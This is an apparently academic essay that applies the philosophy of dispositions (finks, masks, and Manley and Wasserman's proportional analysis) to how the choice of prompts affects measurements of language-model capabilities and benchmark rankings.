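# Proportional analyses of dispositions and the choice of prompts for measuring AI capabilities

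## Dispositions, conditionals and prompts

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would or could behave. Fragility is the standard example: a wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Solubility and irascibility are also dispositions, and several writers on artificial intelligence argue that the capabilities of language models are too. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a disposition. In 2007 and 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed the proportional analysis, on which a thing has a disposition when it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. For a language model, the relevant cases are the many prompts that could set it a task, so on this view measuring a capability depends on the choice of prompts.

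A disposition's stimulus condition is the circumstance in which one expects it to show itself, and its manifestation is the behaviour in which it does so. For the glass, the stimulus condition is being struck and the manifestation is breaking. Everyday words leave both vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises the questions of whether twisting and shaking count as stimuli for fragility, or only striking, and whether a house of cards manifests fragility when it collapses. Philosophers therefore distinguish a conventional name, such as "fragile", from a canonical description, such as "disposed to break when struck", which specifies the stimulus condition and the manifestation. "Good at arithmetic" is a conventional name, so anyone who wants to measure it first has to supply the canonical description, and much of the trouble with prompts arises at this step.

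### The simple conditional analysis

The obvious way to analyse a canonical disposition is with a conditional, an if-then statement about what would happen. With M for the manifestation and C for the stimulus condition, the simple conditional analysis runs:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if it were the case that C.

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the simple conditional analysis in the middle of the twentieth century. On this analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if a corresponding conditional is true of it. The analysis fails because a thing can have the disposition when the conditional is false, and can lack it when the conditional is true.

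A fink removes or supplies a disposition just when the stimulus arrives. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who published the problem in 1994, imagined a device attached to an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. The device senses the conductor and immediately makes the wire dead. The wire is live until then, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. If the device works in reverse, a dead wire becomes live on contact, so it would conduct if touched although it is not disposed to do so beforehand. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, pointed out that the device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker, provided that the manifestation is a flow of current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone. The breaker can then stop the current partway through that time, so the example does not require instantaneous causation.

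A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. For example, a fragile glass packed in enough soft material survives being struck, though the packing does not change the glass itself.

A mimic produces the manifestation of a disposition in a thing that lacks it. In Lewis's example, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but hardly anyone would call it fragile.

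Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen, its best-known recent defenders, hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. It is instead disposed to break when struck without packing, and the conditional gets that disposition right. Lewis had already given a reason to resist this kind of move. Suppose a sorcerer takes a liking to one glass off a production line and resolves to cast a protective spell the instant anyone strikes it. He has not yet done anything to the glass, and it is internally identical to its neighbours. They are fragile, so it is fragile too, though it would not break if struck. The argument assumes that exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, and someone who rejects that assumption can keep the simple analysis.

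Lewis's own repair adds to the conditional the thing's intrinsic properties, which it has in itself, whatever surrounds it. In a slightly simplified form, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to M. On this analysis, the live wire with the circuit-breaker does count as live, because it would conduct if it kept its present internal state.

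The repaired analysis was designed to handle finks, but masks and mimics are still a problem for it. A packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it and still does not break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure helps to bring about its destruction. Lewis thought that such cases only show the need for care in filling in C and M for a particular word. A poison is a substance that kills if someone takes it *without its antidote*, and fragile things break by a direct and standard process, with no angry bystander involved. This reply is reasonable for "poison" but fits poorly with the sorcerer case. As the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the packing means that a glass is not disposed to break when struck, then the glass differs in disposition from an unpacked twin with the same insides.

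### How researchers test a language model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish a question from the text that goes into the model. In two-digit addition, for example, a question is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, with 57 as the correct answer. Someone has to turn the pair into text to put it to a model, and "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" are two wordings of the same question.

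To ask a model several thousand questions, testers write a template of fixed instructions and formatting, and a program inserts each question into it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of tests of cybersecurity knowledge, includes a typical template. It begins with an instruction to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of the right option, followed by a slot for the question, a slot for the choices, and "Answer:" at the end.

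Testers often put worked examples (sample questions with their correct answers, also called few-shot examples) before the question. Two tests in the cybersecurity audit, MMLU-CS and SecEval, can include a fixed block of them. A system prompt is text that the developer or tester places before the user's message to set a role or rules. The one for CTI-Bench, a test on threat intelligence, begins with "You are a cybersecurity expert specializing in cyberthreat intelligence." The prompt is the entire input, including any system prompt and worked examples, the template and the question.

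The model then builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. One sampling setting, the temperature, controls how often the procedure picks something other than the most likely token. The sampling settings affect results, but they stay fixed from here on, so that only the text of the prompt and random sampling can change an output.

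The last element is the scoring rule, which determines what counts as success. It might require the output to match 57 for the addition question, or to give the correct letter for a multiple-choice question. It needs to be chosen as carefully as the prompt. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates. This happened because of a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

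This framework closely matches the vocabulary of dispositions. The stimulus condition for a model's disposition to add correctly is that the model receives an addition question, and the manifestation is a correct answer. A case is one specific way the stimulus condition can occur, as a blow with a spoon is one specific way of striking a glass. One such case is the question "What is 23 + 34?" under a given template and system prompt.

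A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule and a method of averaging. It usually puts each question in one wording, chosen largely by custom. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, keeps a benchmark's original prompt where there is one. Otherwise it takes a standard prompt from HELM or the EleutherAI harness, two widely used toolkits for testing models, and it uses a newly written prompt only when neither has one. This makes results comparable with earlier ones, but gives no reason to think that the wording resembles the ways doctors or patients would ask. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, uses short prompts that are identical for all models, with the stated aim of reducing the variance that comes from prompts. Identical prompts keep that variance out of the table of scores, but they don't make any model less sensitive to wording, and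 a wording that happens to suit one model better than another biases the comparison without anyone noticing.

One exception is *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which covers tests in four languages for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its Spanish tasks have three prompts each and its Finnish tasks have five, but seven of its French tasks have only the single prompt from their original version. For free-text tasks, one of its procedures also samples several outputs per question at a temperature of one and averages the scores, but the wording of the prompt stays the same.

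Two models can get the same score on a benchmark that uses one wording per question, yet differ in how they respond to rephrasing. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with ten sensible wordings, which makes 10,000 cases. It tests 1,000 of these cases, one per question, and reports a score of 70 per cent. One model could earn that score by answering 700 questions correctly in every wording and the other 300 in none. Another could earn it by answering every question correctly in seven of the ten wordings, with the seven varying from question to question. A user who rephrases a failed question will not get a correct answer from the first model but will soon get one from the second.

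Whether real models depend this much on wording has to be measured, and casual checks can mislead. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a single template for all its multiple-choice questions and reports that rephrasing the prompt changed no answers, though the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary it systematically. By contrast, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which studies tests with questions about images, cites work in which small changes of phrasing or structure led to different outputs, and warns that the choice of format may reorder rankings. An unsystematic check on one template is weak evidence for stability, and too weak to extend to other tasks and models.

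### Capabilities as dispositions

Writers on AI have drawn the comparison with the glass themselves. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as "the disposition to perform tasks successfully". They observe that a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, and that dispositions are a natural way to capture this potential. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, apply the idea to language models. A wine glass is fragile because of what would happen if something struck it hard enough, and on their account a model is capable in mathematics because of what it would answer if someone gave it problems of various difficulty. Performance on a benchmark is then a set of manifestations of that disposition under a narrow range of conditions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a similar proposal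 for traits such as suggestibility, in which researchers infer a "latent disposition" from patterns of behaviour across prompts and contexts.

Not every account calls a capability a disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, with more of it always meaning more success. Like the dispositional account, this description assumes that a capability is more than the answers on record. Voudouris and colleagues would go further and deny that any average success rate measures a disposition, because they think a disposition is characterised by how success varies with the demands of the task.

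Those who do speak of dispositions disagree about what has them. Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, because performance drops steeply when the context changes. If they are right, results under two prompt templates belong to two different systems. Harding and Sharadin attribute dispositions to the model alone, meaning its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. They call this choice largely conventional. Of the two views, only theirs lets us ask about a single model across many prompts, and it fits the ordinary practice of trying several prompts on what everyone regards as the same model.

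The boundary also affects masks. A filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs resembles the packing around the glass, since it lies outside the model. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the model itself, and philosophers dispute whether something within a thing can block that thing's own disposition. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink: if a part of the system always prevents the response, then either the system lacks the disposition or someone has misidentified the system. Johansen's *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (2025) defends a theory on which a thing can have a disposition along with an intrinsic property that would keep it from showing. On this theory, a model that refuses to explain a procedure may still be capable of explaining it.

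Two definitions of capability from the AI literature treat prompts very differently. Harding and Sharadin require that there be *some* set of background conditions, including a prompting method, under which the model reliably succeeds when its outputs count as attempts at the task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses the expected score over a distribution Q of questions and a distribution P of prompts. The capability is present if that score stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question, using twenty prompt templates. It scores 90 per cent with one template and 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, with each of the other nineteen. If 90 per cent is reliable enough and the outputs are real attempts, the model has the capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition. Its average score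 with equal weights is (90 + 19 × 25) / 20, or about 28 per cent, so it very probably lacks the capability under the average definition. Dropping fifteen of the weak templates from P raises the average to 38 per cent, though the model has not changed. If a capability is a disposition, which prompts should be used to judge it?

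## The proportional analysis of dispositions

On the proportional analysis, no one prompt decides whether a model has a capability, just as no one blow decides whether a glass is fragile. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, offered this view after arguing that analyses in terms of conditionals face five problems besides finks and masks. Their principle, which the literature labels PROP, runs:

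x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

The left-hand side is the same canonical description as in the simple conditional analysis. Philosophers usually analyse a word like "fragile" by first turning it into "disposed to break when dropped" and then turning that phrase into a conditional. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, points out that Manley and Wasserman keep the first step and change only the second, replacing the single conditional with a great many.

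A C-case is a case in which C holds and which "settles everything causally relevant to the manifestation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This includes the height, the floor, the angle of impact and any packing for a falling glass, and every character of the prompt for a language model. (Philosophers disagree about whether to divide cases more finely, which matters when the outcome depends partly on chance.) Each C-case has its own conditional, which states that x would M if it were in exactly that case. The proportion is the share of these conditionals that are true.

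Manley and Wasserman first required an object to respond in "most" cases of the stimulus condition, then replaced "most" with "some suitable proportion". Vetter repeats their example of Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening although he does so on only about a third of evenings. The suitable proportion depends partly on the stimulus condition and partly on the context in which someone ascribes the disposition.

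Suppose there are n equally weighted cases, and the manifestation would occur in k of them. Then x has the disposition if and only if k/n is at least the suitable proportion, t. For example, take the very narrow capability of multiplying 412 by 367, and 100 sensible wordings of the question. A model that would answer 151,204 to 85 of them has a proportion of 0.85, so it has the capability if t is 0.8 but not if t is 0.95. Simple counting doesn't work for real falls, because they can vary in infinitely many ways.

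Manley and Wasserman still link dispositions to conditionals, although the simple conditional analysis fails, because beliefs about dispositions guide action. Someone who learns that a vase is fragile handles it with care, knowing that many kinds of rough treatment would break it. Learning only that it would break if dropped from exactly one metre would be little help to a person carrying it upstairs. Similarly, a model's success with one wording is of limited use to people who will ask in their own words. Manley and Wasserman don't claim that the link reduces dispositions to conditionals, and Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* describes their position as neutral on reduction.

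### Getting specific

The standard reply to finks and masks is to describe the stimulus condition more exactly, which Manley and Wasserman call "getting specific". Lewis's remark about poisons and Choi and Gundersen's treatment of the packed glass are examples.

A philosopher can make the stimulus condition more specific by adding that no finks, masks or mimics are present, or that conditions are standard. It is hard to spell out what these additions exclude without making the analysis trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics think that "it would break if struck, other things being equal" amounts to "it would break if struck, unless it didn't break", which is as true of a steel bar as of a wine glass.

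The other way is to describe the stimulus in positive, numerical terms. In an illustration from Manley and Wasserman that Vetter quotes, "fragile" might express the disposition to break when dropped on Earth from one metre, onto a solid surface with a hardness of 90A on the Shore durometer scale, through a substance with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, which is about that of air. The description doesn't have to mention masks, because a glass that falls through air isn't in a padded box. The conversational context is supposed to determine the exact condition, and the disposition then corresponds to one precise conditional, namely that the thing would break if it fell in exactly that way.

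Manley and Wasserman's counterexample is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy forces, but if it falls onto one particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. The fall can be perfectly normal, through air onto a hard floor, with no sorcerer or angry bystander nearby. It could be the fall described in the precise conditional above, which would then be true of the block. The block would therefore count as fragile in any context where "fragile" expressed that precise disposition. Manley and Wasserman reply that there is no such context.

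In their second example, which reverses the first, a fragile crystal glass would break in every kind of fall except one. If a context could make "fragile" mean breaking in that one kind of fall, the glass would not count as fragile in that context, and again it is hard to believe that such a context exists. Having one precise disposition is therefore not sufficient for fragility, and having all of them is not necessary.

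Specifying the condition in more detail doesn't help, since for any condition one can imagine a sturdy block with a weak spot that breaks under it. A defender could choose a different condition for each object, such as a fall onto another corner for the block, but only by already knowing that the block is sturdy and the weak corner misleading, which is what the analysis was meant to explain.

Getting specific also fits badly with Lewis's theory. Busck Gundersen (2017), a different philosopher from Choi's ally, assessed strategies for defending the theory against masks and mimics and concluded that none of them saves it, because some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant. If a philosopher may exclude packing from the stimulus condition, she may exclude the circuit-breaker too, and then Lewis's clause requiring the thing to keep an intrinsic property for long enough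 is unnecessary.

Most benchmarks are specific in the same way, because they use one wording per question. Suppose that a weak model fails to multiply 412 by 367 in 99 of 100 wordings and succeeds only in the one that lays the question out as a line in a shop ledger. A strong model succeeds in every wording except the ledger layout, where it misreads the columns as a date. If the testers happen to use the ledger layout, the weak model passes and the strong one fails. On PROP, their proportions are 0.01 and 0.99, so the weak model does not come out ahead at any sensible threshold.

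The comparison with concrete is less secure for the weak model than for the strong one. Nobody thinks the block is really fragile, but many people would say that the ledger layout brought out something the model could do all along. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under some background conditions, so reliable success in that layout could be enough. If the model copies the answer from an old ledger in its training text, the success is a fluke like the chain reaction in the block. If the layout leads the model to carry its digits properly, it seems wrong to dismiss the result. PROP gives the same proportion either way, because it doesn't depend on why a case turns out as it does.

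### Accidental closeness

A defender of the single conditional can also replace the exact height and hardness in the stimulus condition with ranges, so that one conditional covers many falls. Its truth then depends on which of those falls matter. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, "if C were the case, x would M" is true if x does M in the possible situations where C holds that are otherwise most like the actual one (the "closest worlds").

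Accidental closeness, the second of Manley and Wasserman's five problems, arises here. Imagine that the concrete block hangs from a rope with its weak corner pointing at the floor, at exactly the height from which landing on that corner would break it. In the closest world in which it falls, it lands on that corner, so the conditional "the block would break if it fell" is true. Turning the block on its rope makes the conditional false but does not change how fragile the block is.

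Requiring the object to break in every fall within the range instead gives the right result for the block but the wrong one for the crystal glass, which survives one kind of fall. Requiring it to break in at least one fall gets the glass right but the block wrong. To get both right, a rule has to require breaking in some number of cases between one and all, as PROP does. The position of the block on its rope then makes little difference, because the nearest fall is only one of many cases. It may still make some difference, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists closeness to the actual world among the factors that are supposed to affect a case's weight.

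For a language model, the closest case is usually the one that a tester's habits make most likely. Two firms might test the same weak model from the ledger example, one using the ledger layout as its standard template and the other asking a plain question. "If this firm asked the model to multiply 412 by 367, it would answer correctly" is true of the first firm and false of the second. Both firms' reports could be accurate about what would happen in their own offices, and they would differ only because the firms prompt the model differently.

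### Degrees and contexts

Dispositions come in degrees. Vetter lists champagne glasses, ordinary tumblers, bricks and steel bridges, each less fragile than the one before. A conditional is either true or false, so one conditional can at most divide these objects into two groups, without ranking the objects within each group. On PROP, the champagne glass is more fragile than the tumbler because it would break in a greater proportion of cases.

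A conditional analysis could account for degrees of fragility by comparing thresholds, so that the more fragile of two things is the one that breaks at the lower height. This works well if only height varies. It doesn't rank two glasses when one breaks in shorter falls and the other breaks under gentler twisting, because each has the lower threshold on one scale. PROP does rank them, but only once someone has decided how much weight to give falls relative to twists.

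Testing two language models with only one wording loses information about how they differ. Suppose one model succeeds in 95 of the 100 wordings and the other in 70, and their failures are unrelated. If one wording is drawn at random, there is a 28.5 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.30) that only the first model succeeds and a 3.5 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.70) that only the second does. In the remaining 68 per cent of draws, both succeed or both fail, so the test does not separate them.

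A benchmark score is graded, since it is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is already a proportion of the kind that PROP requires, except that the questions vary while the wording stays fixed. Averaging over more questions therefore does not remove an Achilles' heel in the wording. If the ledger layout makes a model fail every multiplication, testing a thousand multiplications in that layout only repeats the same failure.

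Whether people call a thing fragile also depends on the context. A parent of small children may call a thick tumbler fragile, while someone who packs china for a living would not. Manley and Wasserman suggest that the context sets the proportion of cases in which an object would have to break to count as fragile. Suppose the tumbler would break in 40 per cent of cases and a champagne glass in 90 per cent. The parent might require 30 per cent and the packer 60, so the tumbler would meet only the parent's standard. No standard of this kind could include the tumbler and exclude the champagne glass. If each context instead picked out one exact condition, such reversals could occur, and the crystal glass would not count as fragile in a context that picked out its one harmless fall.

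The same holds for the two models with 95 and 70 successes. The makers of a casual quiz might require 60 per cent and accept either model, while a payroll office might require 99 per cent and reject both. No required proportion would accept the second model and reject the first. In a test that uses a single wording, however, switching templates can make the second model pass and the first fail.

This stability depends on the cases and their weights staying the same. If context also affects the weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is supposed to, the order can change. Campers who mostly drop things on grass may rank their cups differently from people with stone floors. Similarly, if the payroll office cares mainly about ledger layouts, the model that does badly on ledgers is the worse one for its purposes. PROP can accommodate both judgements, but it does not give a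 single ranking of the models until someone has fixed the weights.

### Dispositions without a stimulus

Some dispositions have no particular stimulus condition. Manley and Wasserman describe a man who is disposed to talk when happy, when sad, in company and by himself. A speaker who calls him talkative names a manifestation but no stimulus condition, which leaves nothing to put in the if-clause of a conditional. Vetter quotes similar examples from the philosopher Michael Fara, such as a drainpipe disposed to leak. She notes that such dispositions may still have triggers, but ones too various for any general description to cover.

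PROP needs no special clause here, because the cases can be situations of any kind. The man is talkative if he would talk in a suitable proportion of them. Manley and Wasserman think that even fragility may be like this, since breaking for no reason would be relevant to how fragile a thing is. Vetter goes further and drops the stimulus condition from all dispositions.

Some traits of language models have the same form. One model might add warnings to its answers to 30 per cent of all prompts, whether the user asks for a sum, a poem or a recipe, while another does so for 2 per cent. No one type of prompt triggers the warnings, yet the first model is plainly more disposed to give them. No conditional with a particular kind of prompt in its if-clause would capture this difference. To measure it, a tester needs a sample from all the prompts that people might send.

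### Finks and masks in the count

PROP counts cases with finks and masks. Take 1,000 equally weighted ways of striking a wine glass. In 120 of them the blow is too gentle to break it, and in another 50 some packing or a protective spell saves it. The glass breaks in the other 830, so its proportion is 83 per cent. Suppose that the glass is actually in a padded box. The simple conditional becomes false, because the padding is still there in the closest worlds where someone strikes the glass. The proportion stays at 83 per cent, because the count already included the padded cases. A steel bar would break only in the few cases that include a mimic or a fink, so its proportion stays near zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, because the exceptions are counted, Manley and Wasserman can define fragility as the disposition to break when struck, with no clause about normal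 conditions.

Finks and masks do no harm here because they are rare among the cases, but weighting the cases could change that. People routinely pack fragile and valuable things, so a vase that is always kept in a museum crate has padding in nearly all the cases close to its actual situation. If close cases count for much more than distant ones, PROP could imply that the vase is not fragile. Similarly, a system prompt that tells a model to answer only questions about cooking masks its ability to do arithmetic. The mask is harmless if such instructions take up two or three per cent of the prompt space. But if a company offers the model only with that system prompt, and the tester weights prompts by how often they occur in the company's service, the success rate in arithmetic falls to almost zero.

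A mask inside the object is harder to handle, because the cases vary an object's surroundings but not its own make-up. Vetter's own theory likewise holds a vase's constitution fixed across all the relevant possibilities, but not its packing. If a developer trains a model to refuse all arithmetic, the model refuses under every ordinary wording, and the proportion of correct answers is zero. Testers who think the model can still multiply can get a result that matches their judgement by leaving refusals out of the count, on the ground that a refusal is not an attempt, or by adding prompts that get around the training. PROP alone does not justify either step.

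The credit PROP deserves for handling finks is also disputable. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hajek distinguishes the everyday statement that a wire is live from the canonical description, that it is disposed to conduct when touched by a conductor. He argues that finks refute the simple conditional as an analysis of the everyday statement but not of the canonical description. PROP replaces the simple conditional as an analysis of canonical descriptions, so if Hajek is right, finks alone give no reason for that replacement. But he also offers new counterexamples to the simple analysis.

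### The dispute over centring

In 2011, the journal *Mind* published an exchange about these arguments. Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa objected first that philosophers overrate counterexamples. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that someone can have a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. This refutes the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, but not the idea that knowledge is a conjunction of some conditions. Similarly, a concrete block that refutes one conditional analysis does not refute the others. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the block and the crystal glass than to the argument from degrees, which depends only on conditionals being either true or false.

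Their main objection concerns centring, the assumption that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. Given centring, if C is the case, the actual world is the only one that matters to "if C were the case, x would M", so any counterfactual with a true if-clause and a true main clause is itself true. Bonevac, Dever and Sosa argued that the case against conditional analyses, even after careful repair, depends on some form of centring, and that an analyst is free to choose a conditional without it. The assumption is contested. Walters (2011), in *Reply to Ahmed*, defends the principle about true clauses against Arif Ahmed, who rejects Walters's argument for it.

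Suppose the concrete block has actually fallen on its weak corner and shattered. With centring, the conditional "it would break if it fell" is true, so the simple analysis wrongly counts the block as fragile. If we drop centring and let the truth of the conditional depend on a whole neighbourhood of similar falls, the conditional is false, because the block survives most of them, and the counterexample disappears. This also solves the problem of accidental closeness, since the nearest fall no longer decides the matter by itself.

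If the conditional requires the crystal glass to break in every nearby case, the one harmless kind of fall makes it false, and the glass does not count as fragile. The analyst can exclude that kind of fall as abnormal, but then has to say what makes a fall normal without appealing to whether fragile things break in it. Or she can allow a few exceptions, but a conditional that is true when x would M in enough of the nearby cases is very close to PROP.

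Centring also seems to contribute nothing when the if-clause is fully precise. If a description of a fall settles everything that affects whether the block breaks, then the block breaks in every world that fits the description, and the conditional is true whether it depends on all those worlds or only on the nearest. It could be false only if it also depended on falls that nearly fit the description, and then "if it fell in exactly this way" would partly concern other ways of falling. So the argument against using exact figures to make the conditional specific seems to survive the objection, while the argument against looser conditionals is weaker than it first appears.

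Centring does make the problem of the talkative man worse. An if-clause that places no restriction, such as "if he were in some situation or other", is always true. With centring, "if he were in some situation or other, he would talk" is therefore true exactly when he is talking now, which implies that he stops being talkative whenever he pauses. Without centring, the conditional might instead require him to talk in every nearby situation, including those in which he is asleep. Neither version is close to what "talkative" means, so an analyst who gives up centring still needs another treatment of such dispositions.

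Bonevac, Dever and Sosa also claimed that a small variation on the concrete block defeats PROP. PROP is open to this kind of objection because it contains a conditional for every case, so any fault in the conditionals is also a fault in PROP. Vetter found such a fault in 2011 with an object that has a slight chance of surviving every fall, but she blamed the way Manley and Wasserman divide the cases and kept the idea of a proportion. Manley and Wasserman replied to their critics in *Mind* the same year and defended their account, which they said avoids all the standard counterexamples.

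Testers of language models also rely on something like centring. A tester who runs a prompt once, sees the right answer and records that the model would succeed in that case has inferred a conditional from the truth of its two clauses. If the prompt fixes the output, this inference is safe even if centring is false, because every run would give the same answer. If the model samples its tokens at random, it may have been right by luck, and a philosopher who rejects centring can deny that it *would* answer correctly even though it just did.

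## Which prompts belong in the space

Every conditional in PROP starts from a particular C-case, so we have to decide which cases there are before we can calculate a proportion. The stimulus condition C is supposed to settle this, because a prompt belongs to the space if a model that receives it is in C. Only once we know which prompts belong can we ask how much each should count.

Testers who measure a capability usually have a stimulus condition in mind, such as "when asked to solve problem P". If P is the multiplication of 412 by 367, "What is 412 × 367?" clearly meets the condition and a request for a poem about the sea doesn't. Many other prompts are harder to classify. The question could come in Finnish, with two words misspelled, after five solved multiplications or at the end of a forty-page lease. It could come with a hint, a system prompt about cooking, or access to a calculator.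 In all of these cases someone asks the model to multiply the two numbers, but few people would want to count them all.

### Wording, task and system

A change to a prompt may alter the wording, the task or the system under test. Only the wording changes if the model still has to solve the same problem by the same means. The task changes if the new prompt poses a different problem or supplies part of the solution, and the system changes if something besides the model now helps to produce the answer. Only a change of wording adds a case of the disposition that the tester set out to measure, because a new task changes the stimulus condition and a new system means that the disposition belongs to a different object.

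By definition, a paraphrase changes only the wording, although many texts that researchers count as paraphrases change more. Most formatting changes, such as extra spaces, capital letters or "A:" in place of "Answer:", also affect only the wording. Two kinds can change the task as well. When a prompt offers four options for the product of 412 and 367, the model can find the answer without multiplying if only one option ends in 4, as the product must. If the prompt allows only the final number, the model can't write down its working, and a person would regard mental arithmetic as a different task from arithmetic on paper.

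Translating a multiplication question into Finnish doesn't change the arithmetic, but the model now also has to understand Finnish. The Finnish question belongs in the space if the tester wants to know whether the model can multiply for anyone who asks, but not if the claim is only about English. For some problems, translation changes the task itself. For example, a request for a word that rhymes with "glass" has no Finnish counterpart with the same answers.

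A misspelled prompt still presents the same problem if a reader can tell what was meant, but a mistyped digit changes the problem. Whether misspelled prompts belong also depends on the circumstances the tester has in mind. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, follows the philosopher Justin Fisher in treating circumstances as part of a disposition's description. On this view, an interior designer can correctly say that a television set is disposed to break when dropped, and a construction worker can correctly deny it, because the designer means a drop in a house and the worker means a drop on a building site. Similarly, misspelled questions are ordinary in a chat service but out of place in an exam paper.

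Worked examples can show the answer format the tester wants, and they can also show a method. An example that only shows that the answer should be a bare number clarifies the request. But if the example solves another multiplication by splitting one number into hundreds, tens and units, the result shows whether the model can multiply after instruction. Some hints also change the task. "Take your time" contains nothing about the solution, but "Add 123,600, 24,720 and 2,884" turns the multiplication into an addition.

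The forty-page lease changes neither the problem nor the model, so it counts as wording. But the model also has to find the question, which a multiplication test isn't meant to measure, so long irrelevant context is one of the hard cases below.

A system prompt that gives the model a role, such as a patient teacher, also counts as wording. One that restricts the model to cooking is harder to classify. Turyn distinguishes a glass from the larger object made up of the glass and its bubble wrap. The wrap masks the glass's disposition to break, but the larger object isn't disposed to break. Similarly, a company's cooking assistant, made up of a model and a fixed system prompt, may lack the ability to multiply even though the model has that ability and the system prompt masks it. Testers have to say whether they are testing the model or the assistant.

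Giving the model a calculator changes the system under test. The model and calculator together will get any multiplication right if the model passes on the numbers correctly, so a high score mainly shows that the model can use a calculator. A customer may want to know this, but it isn't evidence that the model can multiply by itself.

### Three admission rules

Testers need a rule for applying the distinction between wording and task to thousands of prompts. One candidate is to admit a prompt if it has the same meaning as the original. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases this way, as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. Wahle's examples show that whether two texts mean the same thing can depend on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases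 only if the club is a nightclub. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean nearly the same thing when the listener knows which animal the speaker means, but a listener who dislikes chihuahuas and likes other dogs may take them differently. Testers therefore can't apply the same-meaning rule to two texts without knowing the situation in which someone would use them.

The rule is also too strict if taken literally. "Could you tell me what 412 × 367 is?" is literally a yes-or-no question about the listener's abilities, but people understand it as a request for the product. Excluding polite requests like this would leave out a large share of the ways people ask for things.

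Another rule, which programs can apply fairly easily, admits a prompt if it has the same correct answer as the original. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to a prompt if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. In *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the new version. This check accepts "half an hour" in place of "30 minutes" and rejects "72 hours" in place of "8 days".

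The same-answer rule is too lax on its own. It would admit "What is one more than 151,203?", which has the same correct answer as our multiplication, and it would also admit the multiplication with its answer printed underneath. Both studies avoid most such prompts by making a limited set of changes to an existing question, but which prompts are admitted then depends heavily on the choice of changes.

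The rule can't be applied to the many tasks that have no single correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) tests how novel a model's ideas are by having it describe a creature from another planet. The researchers tried five rewordings of the prompt and collected ten responses per model for each. One rewording specifies that the creature "evolved" on its planet, and another uses "envision" and "alien world". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had a mean novelty score of 3.07 under the original wording, 5.07 under the "evolved" wording and 2.13 under another. Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, it ranked third, joint first and last under those three wordings. Ten responses are few, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But "evolved" may also lead models to think about biology, in which case they were answering a slightly different request.

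A third rule admits a prompt if a competent person, who knows the language, the subject and the situation, would take it as the same request. This rule includes the polite question and excludes "one more than 151,203". It also works for open-ended tasks, though its verdicts there may be uncertain. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose genes from the results of an experiment. Two prompts with similar meanings but slightly different emphasis led the models to choose differently from the same set of borderline genes, even though each prompt gave very stable results when repeated. The researchers accept that the difference could come from the wording or from a subtle change in the criteria the models were given. To apply the rule, a biologist would have to judge whether the two prompts would have led her to choose differently.

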